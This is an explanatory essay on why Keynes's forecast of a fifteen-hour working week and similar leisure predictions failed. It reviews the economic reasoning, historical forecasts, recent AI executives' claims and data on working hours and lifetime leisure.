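# Why past forecasts of technology-driven leisure failed, and what that implies for AI

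## Keynes's forecast and the argument behind it

For more than a century, economists, philosophers and officials have predicted that machines would free most people from most of their work. They reasoned that if a machine lets one person make in an hour what used to take a day, people can have the same goods and far more free time. The British economist John Maynard Keynes made the best-known forecast in 1930, imagining a fifteen-hour working week a hundred years later. People who build artificial intelligence now make similar forecasts, so it matters in practice why his did not come true.

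Keynes was right about economic growth, which looked like the harder part of his forecast at the time, but wrong about working hours. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), he predicted that living standards in "progressive countries" (Europe and North America) would rise between four and eight times in a century. *The 15-Hour Week* (Crafts, 2021) puts British output per person in 2011, after inflation, at a little over five times its 1931 level. In the United States, income per person after tax rose about 7.2-fold, from 7,231 dollars in 1930 to 52,095 dollars in 2024, both in 2017 prices (U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis, *Real Disposable Personal Income*, 2025). Keynes's fifteen-hour week would mean 780 hours of work a year, but employed Americans averaged 1,796 hours in 2024 and employed Germans 1,331, according to OECD figures in JILPT's *Average annual hours actually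 worked per person in employment* (2026).

### Four terms

Leisure is time not spent on paid work, unpaid household work or sleep. Productivity is output per hour worked. According to a calculation in *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), American productivity rose about sixfold between 1930 and 2007.

The other two terms describe how people respond when their hourly pay rises. Suppose a worker who earns £20 an hour for forty hours a week has her pay doubled. She could now earn her old £800 in twenty hours. Because she is richer, she will want more of most things she likes, including free time, so she may work less. Economists call this the income effect. But taking a four-hour Friday afternoon off used to cost her £80 in lost pay and now costs £160, which gives her a reason to work more. This is the substitution effect. The economist Fabrizio Zilibotti points out in *Revisiting Keynes* (2008),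 a collection of responses to Keynes edited by Pecchi and Piga, that theory alone does not determine which effect is stronger.

### From growth to a fifteen-hour week

The essay began in 1928 as a talk that Keynes gave mostly to student societies. He revised it for a lecture in Madrid in June 1930, adding remarks on the slump then setting in. Crafts finds "a back-of-the-envelope flavour" in the forecast, which seems fair. But the essay does make a proper argument, and most of the later disputes are about which of its steps failed.

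Keynes based his forecast on compound growth. By his account, the average person's standard of living hardly changed for some four thousand years before 1700, because important inventions were rare and capital (machines, buildings, ships) did not accumulate. Then both began to compound. He supposed that capital would grow by 2 per cent a year, enough to multiply it about sevenfold in a century, and that technical efficiency would improve by more than 1 per cent a year. He was somewhat encouraged by American factories, where output per head had risen 40 per cent between 1919 and 1925. The fourfold to eightfold rise in living standards that he predicted requires growth of only 1.4 to 2.1 per cent a year. That was a bold forecast in Britain in 1930, after more than a decade of poor growth, but it turned out to be cautious. Zilibotti calculates that across countries with roughly three quarters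 or more of the world's people, output per person grew by 2.9 per cent a year over the second half of the twentieth century, fast enough to quadruple in fifty years.

Economic growth doesn't by itself shorten the working week, because people can take all the gains as goods. Keynes needed a reason for people to stop wanting more, and he found it by dividing needs into two classes. Absolute needs are those that people feel whatever their neighbours have. Keynes gave no examples, but food and warmth are obvious ones. Relative needs are those that people feel only because meeting such needs lifts them above others. He conceded that relative needs may have no limit, because they rise with the general level of wealth. But he thought absolute needs do have a limit, and that people might reach it "much sooner perhaps than we are all of us aware of".

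Keynes's forecast depends heavily on how people divide their spending between absolute and relative needs, and he offered no estimate. Pecchi and Piga remark that he dropped relative needs from the rest of his reasoning, as if they hardly mattered. One of their contributors, Jean-Paul Fitoussi, doubts that even absolute needs stay fixed, because what a person must have to take part in society changes as the society changes.

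Keynes expected that once people had satisfied their absolute needs, they would work less and turn their remaining energy to "non-economic purposes". In modern terms, this assumes that the income effect will outweigh the substitution effect, which Keynes did not discuss. Zilibotti reads the essay as relying on changing preferences as well as rising incomes. On this reading, enjoying free time is partly an acquired ability, like a taste for literature or classical music, and long ages of scarcity have left people good at tolerating work but not very good at living well. They would learn as scarcity receded. Their morals would change too, and Keynes looked forward to a time when everyone would regard the love of money as a possession as "a somewhat disgusting morbidity".

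Keynes wrote that he thought of the change to a life of leisure "with dread". He expected a general nervous breakdown of the kind he believed was already common among the wives of well-off men in England and the United States, who had lost their traditional tasks and found nothing to replace them. He saw the rich as an advance guard, trying out the life that everybody would one day lead, and he thought most of those with an independent income and no duties had "failed disastrously" at it. He trusted that ordinary people would do better with practice.

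Gary Becker and Luis Rayo, also writing in *Revisiting Keynes*, think the example of the rich misled Keynes about working hours. English gentlemen lived on land and financial assets, so their income did not depend on how long they worked. Higher hourly pay gave them little reason to work, and their wealth mainly led them to take more leisure (the income effect). Someone who grows rich on a high hourly wage gives up a lot of income with every hour off. If Becker and Rayo are right, the gentlemen were a poor guide to how a rich working population would behave, though perhaps a decent guide to people who are rich without working.

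Keynes's remedy for the dread was work. For "many ages to come", he wrote, the "old Adam" would be so strong that everybody would need to do some work to be contented. People would do more for themselves than the rich of 1930 did. Beyond that they would "spread the bread thin on the butter", sharing out whatever work remained in three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week. The famous number therefore has an odd origin. Keynes did not calculate how many hours it would take to produce what people need. Fifteen was his guess at how much work would keep them content. (He was thinking of men, as Crafts notes; the essay contains nothing about women taking paid jobs.)

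Keynes's fifteen-hour week is only loosely linked to his growth forecast. Crafts puts the average week of British working men in 1931 at 48.1 hours. If output per hour and pay both rose eightfold, a man could reproduce his 1931 standard of living in six hours a week. Working fifteen hours would give him two and a half times that standard, and he would have to keep working 48 to get the full eightfold rise. To have both the eightfold living standard and the fifteen-hour week, he would need output per hour to rise about 26 times, or 3.3 per cent a year for a century, which is well above the rates Keynes used. Keynes is therefore best read as predicting that people would become able to consume eight times as much but would choose not to consume most of it.

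### Chosen leisure and rationed work

Keynes shifted between two different forecasts. In the first, which can be called chosen leisure, people grow rich enough to prefer free time to more goods, so they choose to work less and turn down overtime. In the second, rationed work, production needs less and less human work, so people have to share what is left, and a worker who asks for overtime can't get it.

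People might work fifteen hours a week because they choose to, or because work is scarce and has to be rationed. They will choose to only if they prefer leisure to the extra goods they could buy by working longer, and they may do so even when an hour of work pays very well. Rationing depends on employers needing less labor, and it won't last if new jobs keep appearing. It also requires someone to divide up the work, and pay can be low because workers competing for scarce hours have little bargaining power.

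Readers of the essay tend to pick one forecast or blend the two. Robert Skidelsky, Keynes's biographer, wrote for Project Syndicate that Keynes thought most people "would have to work only 15 hours a week" to produce what they needed for subsistence and comfort, which treats 15 hours as the amount of work production would require. Pecchi and Piga treat the short week as a rational choice by people whose wages have risen. Keynes's passage on needs supports their reading, but his line about bread and butter fits rationed work much better.

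The idea of rationed work rests on technological unemployment, which Keynes defined as unemployment that arises when people discover ways of saving labour faster than they find new uses for it. For example, if machines displace 100,000 workers in a year and new industries hire 70,000, unemployment rises by 30,000 despite the new jobs.

The phrase "technological unemployment" came into frequent use only in the 1920s, but the worry is much older. Küsters and Schneider (2025), in *What is Technological Unemployment*, trace it through the classical economists. Jean-Baptiste Say argued in 1803 that the harm machines do is temporary and the benefits last, because somebody has to build the machines and cheaper goods raise demand. David Ricardo held a similar view until 1821, when he decided that spending on machinery could reduce the funds that paid workers, so that a country's net income might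 grow while employment fell. Karl Marx expected capitalism to keep producing a "reserve army" of the unemployed. Küsters and Schneider also reviewed 153 articles in twelve leading economics journals and found mostly brief, imprecise definitions. These differ on whether the term means job losses in a single trade or higher unemployment across the economy, and on whether the effect lasts a few months or is permanent, so the same evidence can count for or against the theory depending on the definition.

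Keynes called technological unemployment "only a temporary phase of maladjustment", which seems to conflict with his forecast that people would share out scarce work in 2030. If new uses for labour eventually absorb the workers that technology displaces, work will not be scarce and nobody will need to share it. His view of needs probably offers the best way to reconcile the two claims. People who have enough do not want many new products, so new uses for labour would eventually stop appearing, and the shortage of work would become permanent. This shortage would not reduce anyone's supply of goods. People would share the remaining jobs because they wanted something to do, and the wage would hardly matter.

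That picture assumes that everyone has an income, but Keynes did not explain where it would come from. Robert Solow, another contributor to *Revisiting Keynes*, calls this "utter lack of interest in distributional matters" a serious flaw. Solow argues that where machines can easily replace workers, profits make up a growing share of income. In the extreme case, robots make nearly everything, and workers can live only if they own some of the capital.

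Keynes seems to have dropped the machine version of the argument. Pecchi and Piga doubt that he was ever fully convinced of it, since he did not return to it in later writings. Two of their contributors, Michele Boldrin and David Levine, reject it as an explanation for British unemployment in the 1930s. In a 1943 memorandum, *The Long-Term Problem of Full Employment*, Keynes made employment depend on total spending (consumption plus investment), so work could still run short, but now because of too little spending. He also kept working less as the remedy. In a 1945 letter to the poet T. S. Eliot, which MR Online quotes, he described investment as "first aid" for unemployment and working less as the "ultimate solution".

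### Two misreadings and a missing date

Keynes wrote in the essay that people might soon carry out the operations of agriculture, mining and manufacture with "a quarter of the human effort" they were used to. He expected this within his own lifetime, not by 2030. Readers sometimes take the sentence as a forecast about all work, but it covers only those three sectors and leaves out teachers, nurses, clerks and shop assistants. If half of a country's workers were in the three sectors and output there stayed the same, cutting the effort to a quarter would free three eighths of the whole workforce. Those people might then find other jobs, or everybody might work less.

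The forecast also assumed "no important wars and no important increase in population", conditions that people tend to leave out. A world war broke out nine years later. Bibow (2024), in *Economic Possibilities for Our Grandchildren*, judges that since that war America and western Europe have avoided major wars at home and, after a post-war burst, have broadly kept their population growth in check. The failed condition does not excuse Keynes, because the conditions governed how fast countries would grow rich, and these countries grew rich on schedule anyway, which leaves what people did with the money to be explained.

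A better defence, from Bibow, is that Keynes never put a date on the fifteen-hour week. Keynes wrote that within a hundred years the solution of the economic problem might be no more than "within sight", expected one group after another to be freed from economic necessity, and warned that avarice would still be necessary for at least another century. Bibow concludes that Keynes did not expect fifteen hours to be the general norm by 2030. The text supports this reading, which makes the failure less severe but does not remove it, since even the German figure for 2024 is about 70 per cent above 780 hours.

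Economists have put forward many reasons why richer people went on working. Holt (2024), in *A reappraisal of Keynes's "Economic possibilities for our grandchildren"*, takes six from Bibow, and the contributors to *Revisiting Keynes* supply others. The main candidates are these:

- Higher pay made free time more expensive, and this substitution effect cancelled much of the income effect.
- New uses for human labour kept pace with the machines, so work never became scarce enough to ration.
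- Entrepreneurs kept inventing goods that nobody in 1930 knew to want.
- People compete for positional goods, whose value lies in having more or better than others, or which only the highest bidders can get.
- Work became more enjoyable, or people never acquired the taste for leisure that Keynes hoped for.
- The gains from growth went disproportionately to people at the top, and many others could not afford to work less.
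- Employers, unions and governments set working hours, and a single worker can seldom trade pay for time.

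## Other forecasts of a short working week, from Franklin to the AI companies

Writers before and after Keynes also gave figures for a short working week. Some said that short hours were technically possible, some that they were desirable, and some that they would actually come. Popular articles often list these writers alongside Keynes as failed prophets, but the fact that people kept working long hours disproves only the claims that short hours would come.

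In *The Elusive Leisure Society*, the leisure researcher A. J. Veal (2009) reviewed decades of books and articles to check what writers had predicted. Nearly all expected working hours to keep falling. But several whom later scholars credit with predicting a "leisure society" never did, and many thought more free time would be a serious problem.

### Claims that short hours were possible

Benjamin Franklin wrote in a 1784 letter, *To Benjamin Vaughan*, that if every man and woman did four hours of useful work a day, they could produce all "the necessaries and comforts of life" and have the rest of the day for leisure. Editors later printed the letter as the essay *On luxury, idleness, and industry*. Franklin credited the calculation to "some political arithmetician" whom he did not name. He gave no date, and his argument did not depend on future machines. He thought want persisted because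 so many people worked at things that were neither necessary nor convenient, so his four hours was a claim about the economy of 1784.

American engineers and economists made many similar calculations in the 1930s. The economist Stuart Chase collected many of them in *The Economy of Abundance* (1934), which The Roots of Progress' *Why didn't we get the four-hour workday?* quotes at length. The technocrats, a movement that wanted engineers to run the economy, promised every North American family $20,000 a year (about $400,000 today) for a sixteen-hour week. The engineer Walter Polakov thought four six-hour days a week, fifty weeks a year, would be enough. The designer Buckminster Fuller calculated that four million Americans, each working 52 seven-hour days a year, could meet the country's survival needs. That averages about twelve hours a year for each of its roughly 125 million people.

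The figures differ so much largely because each author had a different standard of living in mind. Fuller assumed bare survival, and the technocrats assumed a rich family's income. The Roots of Progress doubts that all of these were meant as predictions, and the doubt seems justified for Chase at least. He complained that capitalism wasted labour, and he wanted an "Industrial General Staff" to direct the economy and stop the waste. Nobody put such a body in charge, so the later history of working hours doesn't refute him. Even so, some of the sums look wrong. After ninety more years of invention, an American family of four on average after-tax income has only about half of what the technocrats promised, even though people work far more than sixteen hours a week.

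The best-known figures from the 1960s also began as a statement of what was possible. In *The Overworked American* (1991), the economist Juliet Schor recalled an estimate that Americans could by then have a twenty-hour week, a six-month working year or retirement at 38. Veal traced the estimate to a Time magazine article that cited unidentified testimony to a Senate subcommittee in 1967, but could not find the testimony itself. The witness was almost certainly Juanita Kreps, an economist at Duke University. The year, the subcommittee and the figures all match her testimony of 7 June 1967, printed in the Senate Special Committee on Aging's *Retirement and the Individual* (1967).

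Kreps started from a projection that total output would grow by a little over 4 per cent a year and population by 1.5 per cent. If working time stayed the same, output per person would rise from $3,181 in 1965 to about $5,800 in 1985. If Americans instead kept their 1965 standard of living and took all the growth as free time, they would need to work only about 55 per cent as much (3,181 divided by 5,800). That would cut a forty-hour week to 22 hours, or a 49-week working year to 27 weeks. If they took all the free time at the end of their careers, they could retire at 38.

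She told the senators that this was "not likely". In a case she considered more realistic, she supposed that Americans would divide growth roughly as they had earlier in the century, taking two thirds as goods and one third as leisure. The working week would then shrink by two and a half hours in thirteen years, to 37½ hours in 1980, and there would also be an extra week of holiday and time to retrain 1 per cent of the workforce each year. This projection is much more cautious than the 22-hour week for which people cite her testimony.

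### Claims that short hours were desirable

Thomas More's *Utopia* (1516) describes a society with a six-hour working day, and Tommaso Campanella's *City of the Sun* (1602) describes one with a four-hour day. Neither work was a forecast, and nor was the title essay of *The right to be lazy, and other studies* (English edition, 1907), which the French socialist Paul Lafargue first published in 1880. He wanted workers to insist on a maximum of three hours a day.

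Lafargue did not expect machines to shorten the working day on their own. An ancient Greek poet had welcomed the water-mill as the end of toil for the slave women who ground grain, but Lafargue remarked that the promised leisure had never come. In knitting, his own example, a good hand-knitter made five meshes a minute and some machines made 30,000, so a minute of machine work replaced a hundred hours of hand-knitting. Yet workers had "redoubled" their efforts, as if to compete with the machine. Much labour had also gone into serving the rich. He cited the 1861 census of England and Wales, which counted 1,208,648 domestic servants, slightly more than all the textile workers and miners together. Listing Lafargue among the failed forecasters is a mistake, because he was already trying to explain why higher productivity had not shortened the working day.

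Edward Bellamy's novel *Looking Backward* (1888) describes Boston in the year 2000, where everyone serves in a national "industrial army" from age 21 to 45 and then retires. Bellamy shortened the working life but set no standard week, and people in more unpleasant jobs work fewer hours. In a postscript he called the book a serious forecast, but he was predicting that the nation would take over industry and pay everyone equally, with short careers as a result.

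The British philosopher Bertrand Russell argued in his essay "In Praise of Idleness" (1932) that four hours' work a day should entitle a person to the necessities and elementary comforts of life. His evidence was the First World War, when a small part of the population had kept everyone else supplied. He set no date for the four-hour day. He assumed that people would share the work evenly and settle for elementary comforts, and he wanted schools to teach them how to enjoy their free time.

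Lists of these forecasts sometimes include George Bernard Shaw alongside Russell. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *The Elusive Search For 'Golden Age of Leisure'*, Shaw predicted that people would work two hours a day by 1980. The newspaper cites no speech or book for the claim, so the prediction is best left out.

### Predictions that short hours would come

Many of the predictions that gave a date come from the 1950s and 1960s, when American productivity was growing by more than 3 per cent a year. In 1950 the Associated Press told readers not to be surprised if the law fixed a 35-hour or even a 20-hour week by 2000, as Spak (2014) recounts in *When Did Americans Stop Dreaming of Leisure Time?* In Britain, Michael Dower predicted in his essay *The Fourth Wave* (1965) that the basic industrial week would be 30 hours by 2000, and worried about how so many people in cars would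 affect the countryside. The physicist Dennis Gabor considered the coming "Age of Leisure" one of the three great dangers to civilisation, along with nuclear war and overpopulation, and expected it to reach the West and the Soviet Union within a generation.

Time's *The Futurists* (1966) went further on income than the other forecasts. By 2000, machines would produce so much that everyone in the United States would be, in effect, "independently wealthy". With government benefits, even families without work would have $30,000 to $40,000 a year. Gizmodo's *What to do with all this leisure time?* converts the higher figure to just under $250,000 in 2007 money. John Fisher, one of the forecasters in the article, expected that by 1984 people would spend 25 years in education, 25 at work and 25 enjoying the results, because there wouldn't be enough work to go around.

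The most detailed figures are in *The Year 2000* (1967), by the strategist Herman Kahn and his colleague Anthony Wiener, which Veal examines. At the time, Americans who worked more or less full time averaged about 2,000 hours a year. Kahn and Wiener estimated that this would fall to between 1,700 and 1,900 by 2000 if the post-war trend continued. But they thought people would probably start taking more of their gains as leisure, which could bring the figure well below 1,500 and possibly below 1,000. One of their scenarios has people working 1,600 hours a year, and another, for a leisure-oriented society, has them working 1,100 hours over 147 days.

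As Veal notes, they gave no reason to expect this change of habit. Their simple extrapolation has proved far more accurate than their scenarios. The American average of 1,796 hours in 2024 falls within its range, although that average includes part-time workers and their extrapolation did not.

Slower growth, which Veal suggests may explain why the forecast was wrong, can explain only a small part of the error. Kahn and Wiener seem to have assumed that productivity would rise by 3 per cent a year, or about 150 per cent by 2000, but it rose by about 85 per cent. If Americans had taken a third of the gains as leisure, as in Kreps's realistic case, a rise of 150 per cent would have cut annual hours from 2,000 to 1,600, and a rise of 85 per cent would have cut them to about 1,700. The slowdown therefore accounts for about a hundred hours of the gap between the forecast of 1,100 and the actual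 figure. The rest must come from how people and employers used the growth they got.

Other forecasters thought more about pay than about hours. In March 1964 the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964) sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum about "cybernation", the combination of computers with self-regulating machines. *Own the Machine*, a magazine article of the same year, summarises the argument that machines would do so much of the work that human labour would "command less and less income", and that the government should therefore guarantee everyone an adequate income as a right. The economist Robert Theobald, in *Cybernation and Human Rights* (1964), described systems of machines that would "do all the work" and practically repair themselves, with a few people sitting at the computers. These forecasts were wrong in the short run, as American unemployment fell from 5.2 per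 cent in 1964 to 3.5 per cent in 1969.

### Doubts at the time

The political scientist Sebastian de Grazia observed in *Of Time, Work and Leisure* (1962) that wise men had been predicting more free time every half century since the industrial revolution, and that "up to now they have all been wrong about it". He thought it safer to forecast the future of machines than the future of free time.

De Grazia did not follow his own advice. In a newspaper report reprinted in Gizmodo's *16-Hour Work Week by Year 2020 (1967)*, he forecasts an average working week of 31 hours, or perhaps only 21, by 2000, and 26 hours, or even 16, by 2020. If the report is accurate, then within five years of publishing his book, even the best-known sceptic of the period had come to expect a large fall in working hours.

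Gilbert Burck raised a more specific objection in Fortune in 1970, which the magazine's *The leisure revolution that never came* (2014) recalls. More Americans were taking jobs in health care, education and government, where Burck expected productivity to rise more slowly than in factories. A forecast that applied factory growth rates to the whole economy would therefore overstate how much labour the country could spare. In *Leisure time crisis*, a radio talk, Ross Wilhelm of the University of Michigan also said that people were overestimating the coming fall in the working week. The dissenters in a 1965 Time story on computers argued that society had always created new work when old jobs went, and Time has since conceded that they were closer to the truth.

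### What the predictions assumed

The people who really did predict short hours disagreed about dates and figures, but they mostly relied on the same three assumptions.

- **A fixed idea of enough.** Fisher's remark that there wouldn't be enough work to go around makes sense only if people stop wanting more things for others to make or do. Gabor likewise imagined a small minority producing enough to keep everyone else "in idle luxury", as if luxury were a fixed quantity.
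- **Gains that reach everyone.** Time's writers made all Americans rich by 2000 with a passing mention of government benefits. The Triple Revolution committee is the exception here. Its members thought that the gains would not spread through wages, which is why they asked for a guaranteed income.
- **Hours that adjust by themselves.** Kahn and Wiener expected Americans to turn growth into leisure without saying who would change the schedules. The Associated Press did at least suppose that there would be a law.

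In her testimony to the Senate Special Committee on Aging, Kreps doubted the third assumption. She said that attempts to shorten the working week had met with little success, and that most of the argument at the last hearings on the subject had been against a shorter week. Meanwhile, the country was drifting towards early retirement, largely to deal with unemployment. She questioned whether this was the kind of leisure people most wanted, and asked where in public life anyone considered the question.

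### Forecasts since 2023

The recent forecasts come mostly from company heads and investors. Schawbel (2026), in *AI will not give you Fridays off*, cites several of them and disagrees. Jamie Dimon, head of the bank JPMorgan Chase, expects AI to bring a week of three and a half or four days within a few decades. Bill Gates, co-founder of Microsoft, has raised the possibility of a two-day week.

Dimon's forecast is the closest to those of the 1960s. People still have jobs, the gains reach them, and employers somehow shorten the week. It requires only modest technical progress. A worker who goes from five days to three and a half on the same weekly pay needs an hourly rise of 43 per cent, which productivity growth of 1.2 per cent a year would cover in thirty years. American productivity grew about twice as fast as that between 1930 and 2007 without producing a three-and-a-half-day week, so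 growth of this size is not enough by itself.

Mark Dixon, head of the office-space company IWG, rejects the forecast on similar grounds. Schawbel reports that Dixon thinks businesses under cost pressure can't pay the same wages for fewer hours, and will fill any time AI saves with new tasks. Dixon rents out offices, so he benefits if people keep coming to them. His point about wages also fails if output per hour rises enough for a firm to afford the same pay for less time. His point about new tasks is harder to dismiss, since the dissenters of 1965 said much the same and were right.

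Gates goes further than Dimon. On American television in February 2025, he said that people would not be needed "for most things" and wondered whether they should work two or three days a week. He made an exception for activities people would want to keep for themselves, such as playing baseball. His suggestion resembles Keynes's idea of sharing out whatever work remains. It assumes that demand for what machines can provide will outgrow demand for what requires people.

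In a public conversation with the British prime minister Rishi Sunak in November 2023, Elon Musk went beyond predicting a shorter working week. He said there would come a point where "no job is needed", though people could still have one for personal satisfaction. He has also spoken of a "universal high income", an idea that assumes, as earlier forecasts did, that the gains will reach everyone, and leaves open who would pay it.

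Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, expected great shared prosperity in his essay *The Intelligence Age* (2024), but he didn't promise a short working week. He said he had no fear that people would run out of things to do, even if those things would not look like real jobs today. He shares Musk's optimism about how far the gains could spread, but not the assumption that people have a fixed idea of enough.

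Musk's forecast is new in claiming that the economy will not need human work at all. Theobald came close to this in 1964 but still expected a few people to run the machines, and most of the other forecasters expected everyone to work a few hours a day. With full automation (machines able to do every task at least as well as people and more cheaply), a forecast of short hours doesn't have to assume that wants are limited, because machines could meet new wants too. Hours could fall even if nobody preferred leisure, because nobody would pay for human work. The outcome would then depend on whether the gains reach people who can't sell their labour, the question that Solow accused Keynes of ignoring. The history of working hours is strong evidence against Dimon's forecast but much weaker evidence against Musk's, because employers needed people throughout that history.

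## What happened to working hours

How badly Keynes's forecast failed depends on how work is measured. Hours per worker fell by much less than he expected. Hours per adult, which also counts people without jobs, fell only slightly in the United States. His forecast looks better when hours are measured over a lifetime, because people now live much longer. By one calculation, a young British man can expect more time off work over his life than Keynes would have predicted.

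### Hours per worker

Americans in full-time jobs worked about 69 hours a week in 1830, 47 in 1930 and just under 39 in 1970, according to figures compiled by Friedman (2015) in *Work and Consumption in an Era of Unbalanced Technological Advance*. The work week then stopped falling. It was 38.5 hours in 1980, 39.2 in 2007 and 38.5 again in 2012.

Friedman considers Keynes's forecast roughly consistent with the century before it, which seems generous. The American week had shortened by 22 hours in that century. Another 22-hour fall would have brought it to 25 hours by 2030, and another fall of the same proportion only to 32. Keynes's forecast of 15 hours therefore required the decline to speed up. The actual week is 39 hours, 24 more than he forecast. Between 10 and 17 of those hours are due to his expecting a faster decline, and the rest are due to the decline having stopped.

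Friedman joined three sources to make the American series, and one of the joins falls between 1970 and 1980, just where the trend breaks. The change of source could have created or exaggerated that break. But the OECD's annual figures, which JILPT reprints, show the same pattern without that join, with American hours falling by less than 5 per cent in the 39 years after 1985.

| Annual hours per worker | 1985 | 2000 | 2024 | Change, 1985–2024 |
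|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,882 | 1,880 | 1,796 | −5% |
| United Kingdom | 1,613 | 1,526 | 1,512 | −6% |
| Italy | 1,859 | 1,828 | 1,709 | −8% |
| France | 1,654 | 1,542 | 1,491 | −10% |
| Germany | 1,666 | 1,465 | 1,331 | −20% |
| Sweden | 1,401 | 1,489 | 1,431 | +2% |
| Japan | 2,093 | 1,821 | 1,617 | −23% |

Working hours kept falling in much of Europe, but Swedish hours rose until 2000 and are still slightly above their 1985 level, and British hours have barely changed since 2000. People in Japan worked more hours a year than Americans in 1985 and now work clearly fewer.

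The OECD warns against using these figures to compare countries in a single year, because the sources and methods differ. For example, Crafts uses a series that puts British hours at 1,641 in 2011, while the OECD has 1,492 for 2010. Changes within one country are more reliable, but the averages include part-time workers, so they fall when more people take part-time jobs, even if nobody's full-time week gets shorter.

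### Hours per adult and work at home

Average hours per worker can fall while average hours across the whole population stay the same, if more people take jobs. This is largely what happened in the United States. *A Century of Work and Leisure* (Ramey and Francis, 2009) estimates how Americans aged 14 and over divided their time between 1900 and 2005. Weekly hours of paid work fell by almost 16 per worker over the century, but by less than five per person, from 27.7 to 23.0.

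Their estimate for 1900, the starting point, is 53 hours a week per worker. This is lower than the figures people often quote, which tend to come from manufacturing, where the scheduled week was about 59 hours. But factories employed only a fifth of American workers. Farm workers averaged 46 hours a week over the year, and government employees 36.

Among people aged 25 to 54, men's paid work fell from 49.4 hours a week to 36.8, counting men without jobs as zero, while women's rose from 7.9 hours to 26.1. Women's rise more than offset men's fall, so the average for the age group went from 29.6 hours to 31.3. (Amory Gethin and Emmanuel Saez find a similar offset when they compare poorer and richer countries, according to NBER's *Variation in Working Hours Across Countries and Over Time* (2025).) The whole fall in hours per person came from the young and the old. Americans over 65 cut their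 paid work from 19.3 hours a week to 4.2. Those aged 14 to 17 cut theirs from 20.7 to 2.9, but most of that time went to schoolwork, which rose from 6.3 hours to 24.0.

Ramey and Francis estimate that Americans aged 25 to 54, including those without jobs, worked an average of 27.6 hours a week in 1930, when the Depression had already begun, and 31.3 in 2005. If a husband worked the fifteen-hour week Keynes predicted and his wife had no job, the couple would average seven and a half hours per person.

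Hours of paid work alone don't show how much free time people have, because a woman who takes a job and does less housework may have as much free time as before. Women aged 25 to 54 did about 50 hours of housework and child care a week in 1900 and 31 in 2005. Men of the same age went from under 4 hours to 17. The average for both sexes fell by less than two hours.

Ramey and Francis estimated leisure by starting with the 168 hours in a week and subtracting paid work, housework, school, commuting and a fixed 77 hours for sleeping, eating and washing. For everyone aged 14 and over, leisure rose from 36.9 hours in 1900 to 40.6 in 2005. For those aged 25 to 54, it rose from 32.5 hours to 37.1 by 1980, then fell back to 32.2. The early figures rest on small, scattered studies of housework. Under deliberately extreme assumptions, mostly about how much housework people did, leisure in the first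 two decades was about three hours lower, which would raise the century's gain to about seven hours a week.

Aguiar and Hurst (2007) used some of the same surveys but reached a more cheerful conclusion in *Measuring Trends in Leisure*. They found that between 1965 and 2003 leisure rose by six to nine hours a week for American men and by four to eight for women, depending on the definition. Their data came from time diaries, in which people account for all 24 hours of a day. Diaries are generally more accurate than asking people how long they work, because people tend to overstate it. The sample covered adults aged 21 to 65 who had not retired, and the main comparisons adjust for changes in age, education and family.

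In the 2006 working-paper version, Aguiar and Hurst report that men spent 11.6 fewer hours a week on paid work, including commuting and breaks, and 3.7 more on housework. Women cut their housework by about 11 hours and took on a few more hours of paid work. Total work fell by nearly the same amount for both sexes, 7.9 hours for men and 7.7 for women.

Much of the disagreement between the two studies is about what counts as work. Ramey and Francis treat most child care as household work, while Aguiar and Hurst leave it out of their measure of housework, partly because the 2003 survey recorded it differently from earlier ones. Aguiar and Hurst also count meals and breaks at the workplace as work. By their measure, men's work fell by about eleven hours a week, but only about six of those hours were actual work, and most of the other five came from shorter breaks. A man who takes a shorter lunch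 at the factory and gets home earlier has probably gained something, but less than he would from five fewer hours on the production line. Ramey and Francis also took paid hours from official labour surveys instead of the diaries.

Even the more generous estimate, from Aguiar and Hurst, is only about a quarter of the forecast gain. Cutting the American work week from its 1930 length to fifteen hours would have freed 32 hours a week.

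They also found that the gain in leisure was unequal. Americans with more and less education had roughly the same amount of leisure in 1965, but those with less education gained the most over the next four decades, while the pay of the better educated rose faster. This is hard to explain with a simple theory of income effects. Leisure grew over long periods as people became richer, yet by 2003 the people with the highest pay had the least leisure.

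### Lifetime hours

Crafts makes the best case that Keynes was less wrong than he looks, starting with a comparison of weekly hours. Eight hours' sleep a night leaves 112 waking hours a week. In 1931, after allowing for holidays, sickness and part-time jobs, British workers averaged 46.5 hours of paid work a week. That left 65.5 hours for leisure and unpaid work, which Crafts does not separate. A fifteen-hour week would have left 97 hours, or 48.1 per cent more. By 2011 the actual figure was 80.4 hours, a rise of 22.7 per cent, which is less than half the increase that a fifteen-hour week would have brought.

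But that comparison leaves out retirement, so Crafts calculated how a 20-year-old man could expect to divide the rest of his waking life.

1. **Years in retirement.** For each age from 50 upwards, Crafts took the number of years a man of that age could expect to live. He weighted it by the chance that a man of 20 would survive to that age, still be in the labour force, and then retire. Adding these up gives 4.66 years of retirement at 1931 rates and 16.37 years at 2011 rates.
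2. **Hours of paid work.** A man of 20 could expect to live another 47.1 years in 1931 and another 59.4 in 2011. Subtracting retirement leaves 42.4 years and 43.0 years. Multiplied by annual hours (2,417 and 1,641), these give lifetime totals of 102,577 hours and 70,612 hours.
3. **Everything else.** The remaining waking hours are leisure and unpaid work. They rose from 172,675 to 276,522, or by 60.1 per cent.

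Men lived about twelve years longer and spent nearly all of those years retired, so about two thirds of the extra time off work came in retirement. The gain before retirement was only 24.3 per cent, and almost half of that came from holidays, which rose from 2.2 weeks a year to 5.8.

Keynes made no forecast for a whole lifetime, so Crafts constructed one. Experts in the 1930s expected death rates to fall for another thirty years among people under 70 and to stay the same among older people. This would have produced roughly the life expectancy that Britain reached in 1961, so Crafts assumed that Keynes would have expected the 1961 level for 2030. With a fifteen-hour week, leisure and unpaid work would then rise by 50.7 per cent if people retired at 65, or by 53.1 per cent if they retired at 60, as civil servants already could in 1930. The actual rise was 60.1 per cent.

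Robert and Edward Skidelsky object that people get much of this leisure at the end of life, when they are less able to enjoy it. Crafts tested this by counting an hour in retirement as worth half as much as an earlier one. The actual gain then drops to about 44 per cent, which is below the forecast with retirement at 65 (about 51 per cent) and level with the forecast with retirement at 60. Crafts's totals imply that an hour in retirement has to be worth at least 70 per cent of an earlier hour for the outcome to beat the first forecast, and at least 49 per cent to beat the second. Crafts thinks that retirement time is worth a lot, and cites surveys from 2011 to 2015 in which British people aged 65, 70 and 85 were more satisfied with their lives than people at any age between 20 and 65. However, these surveys don't show how much an extra free hour is worth to someone aged 35.

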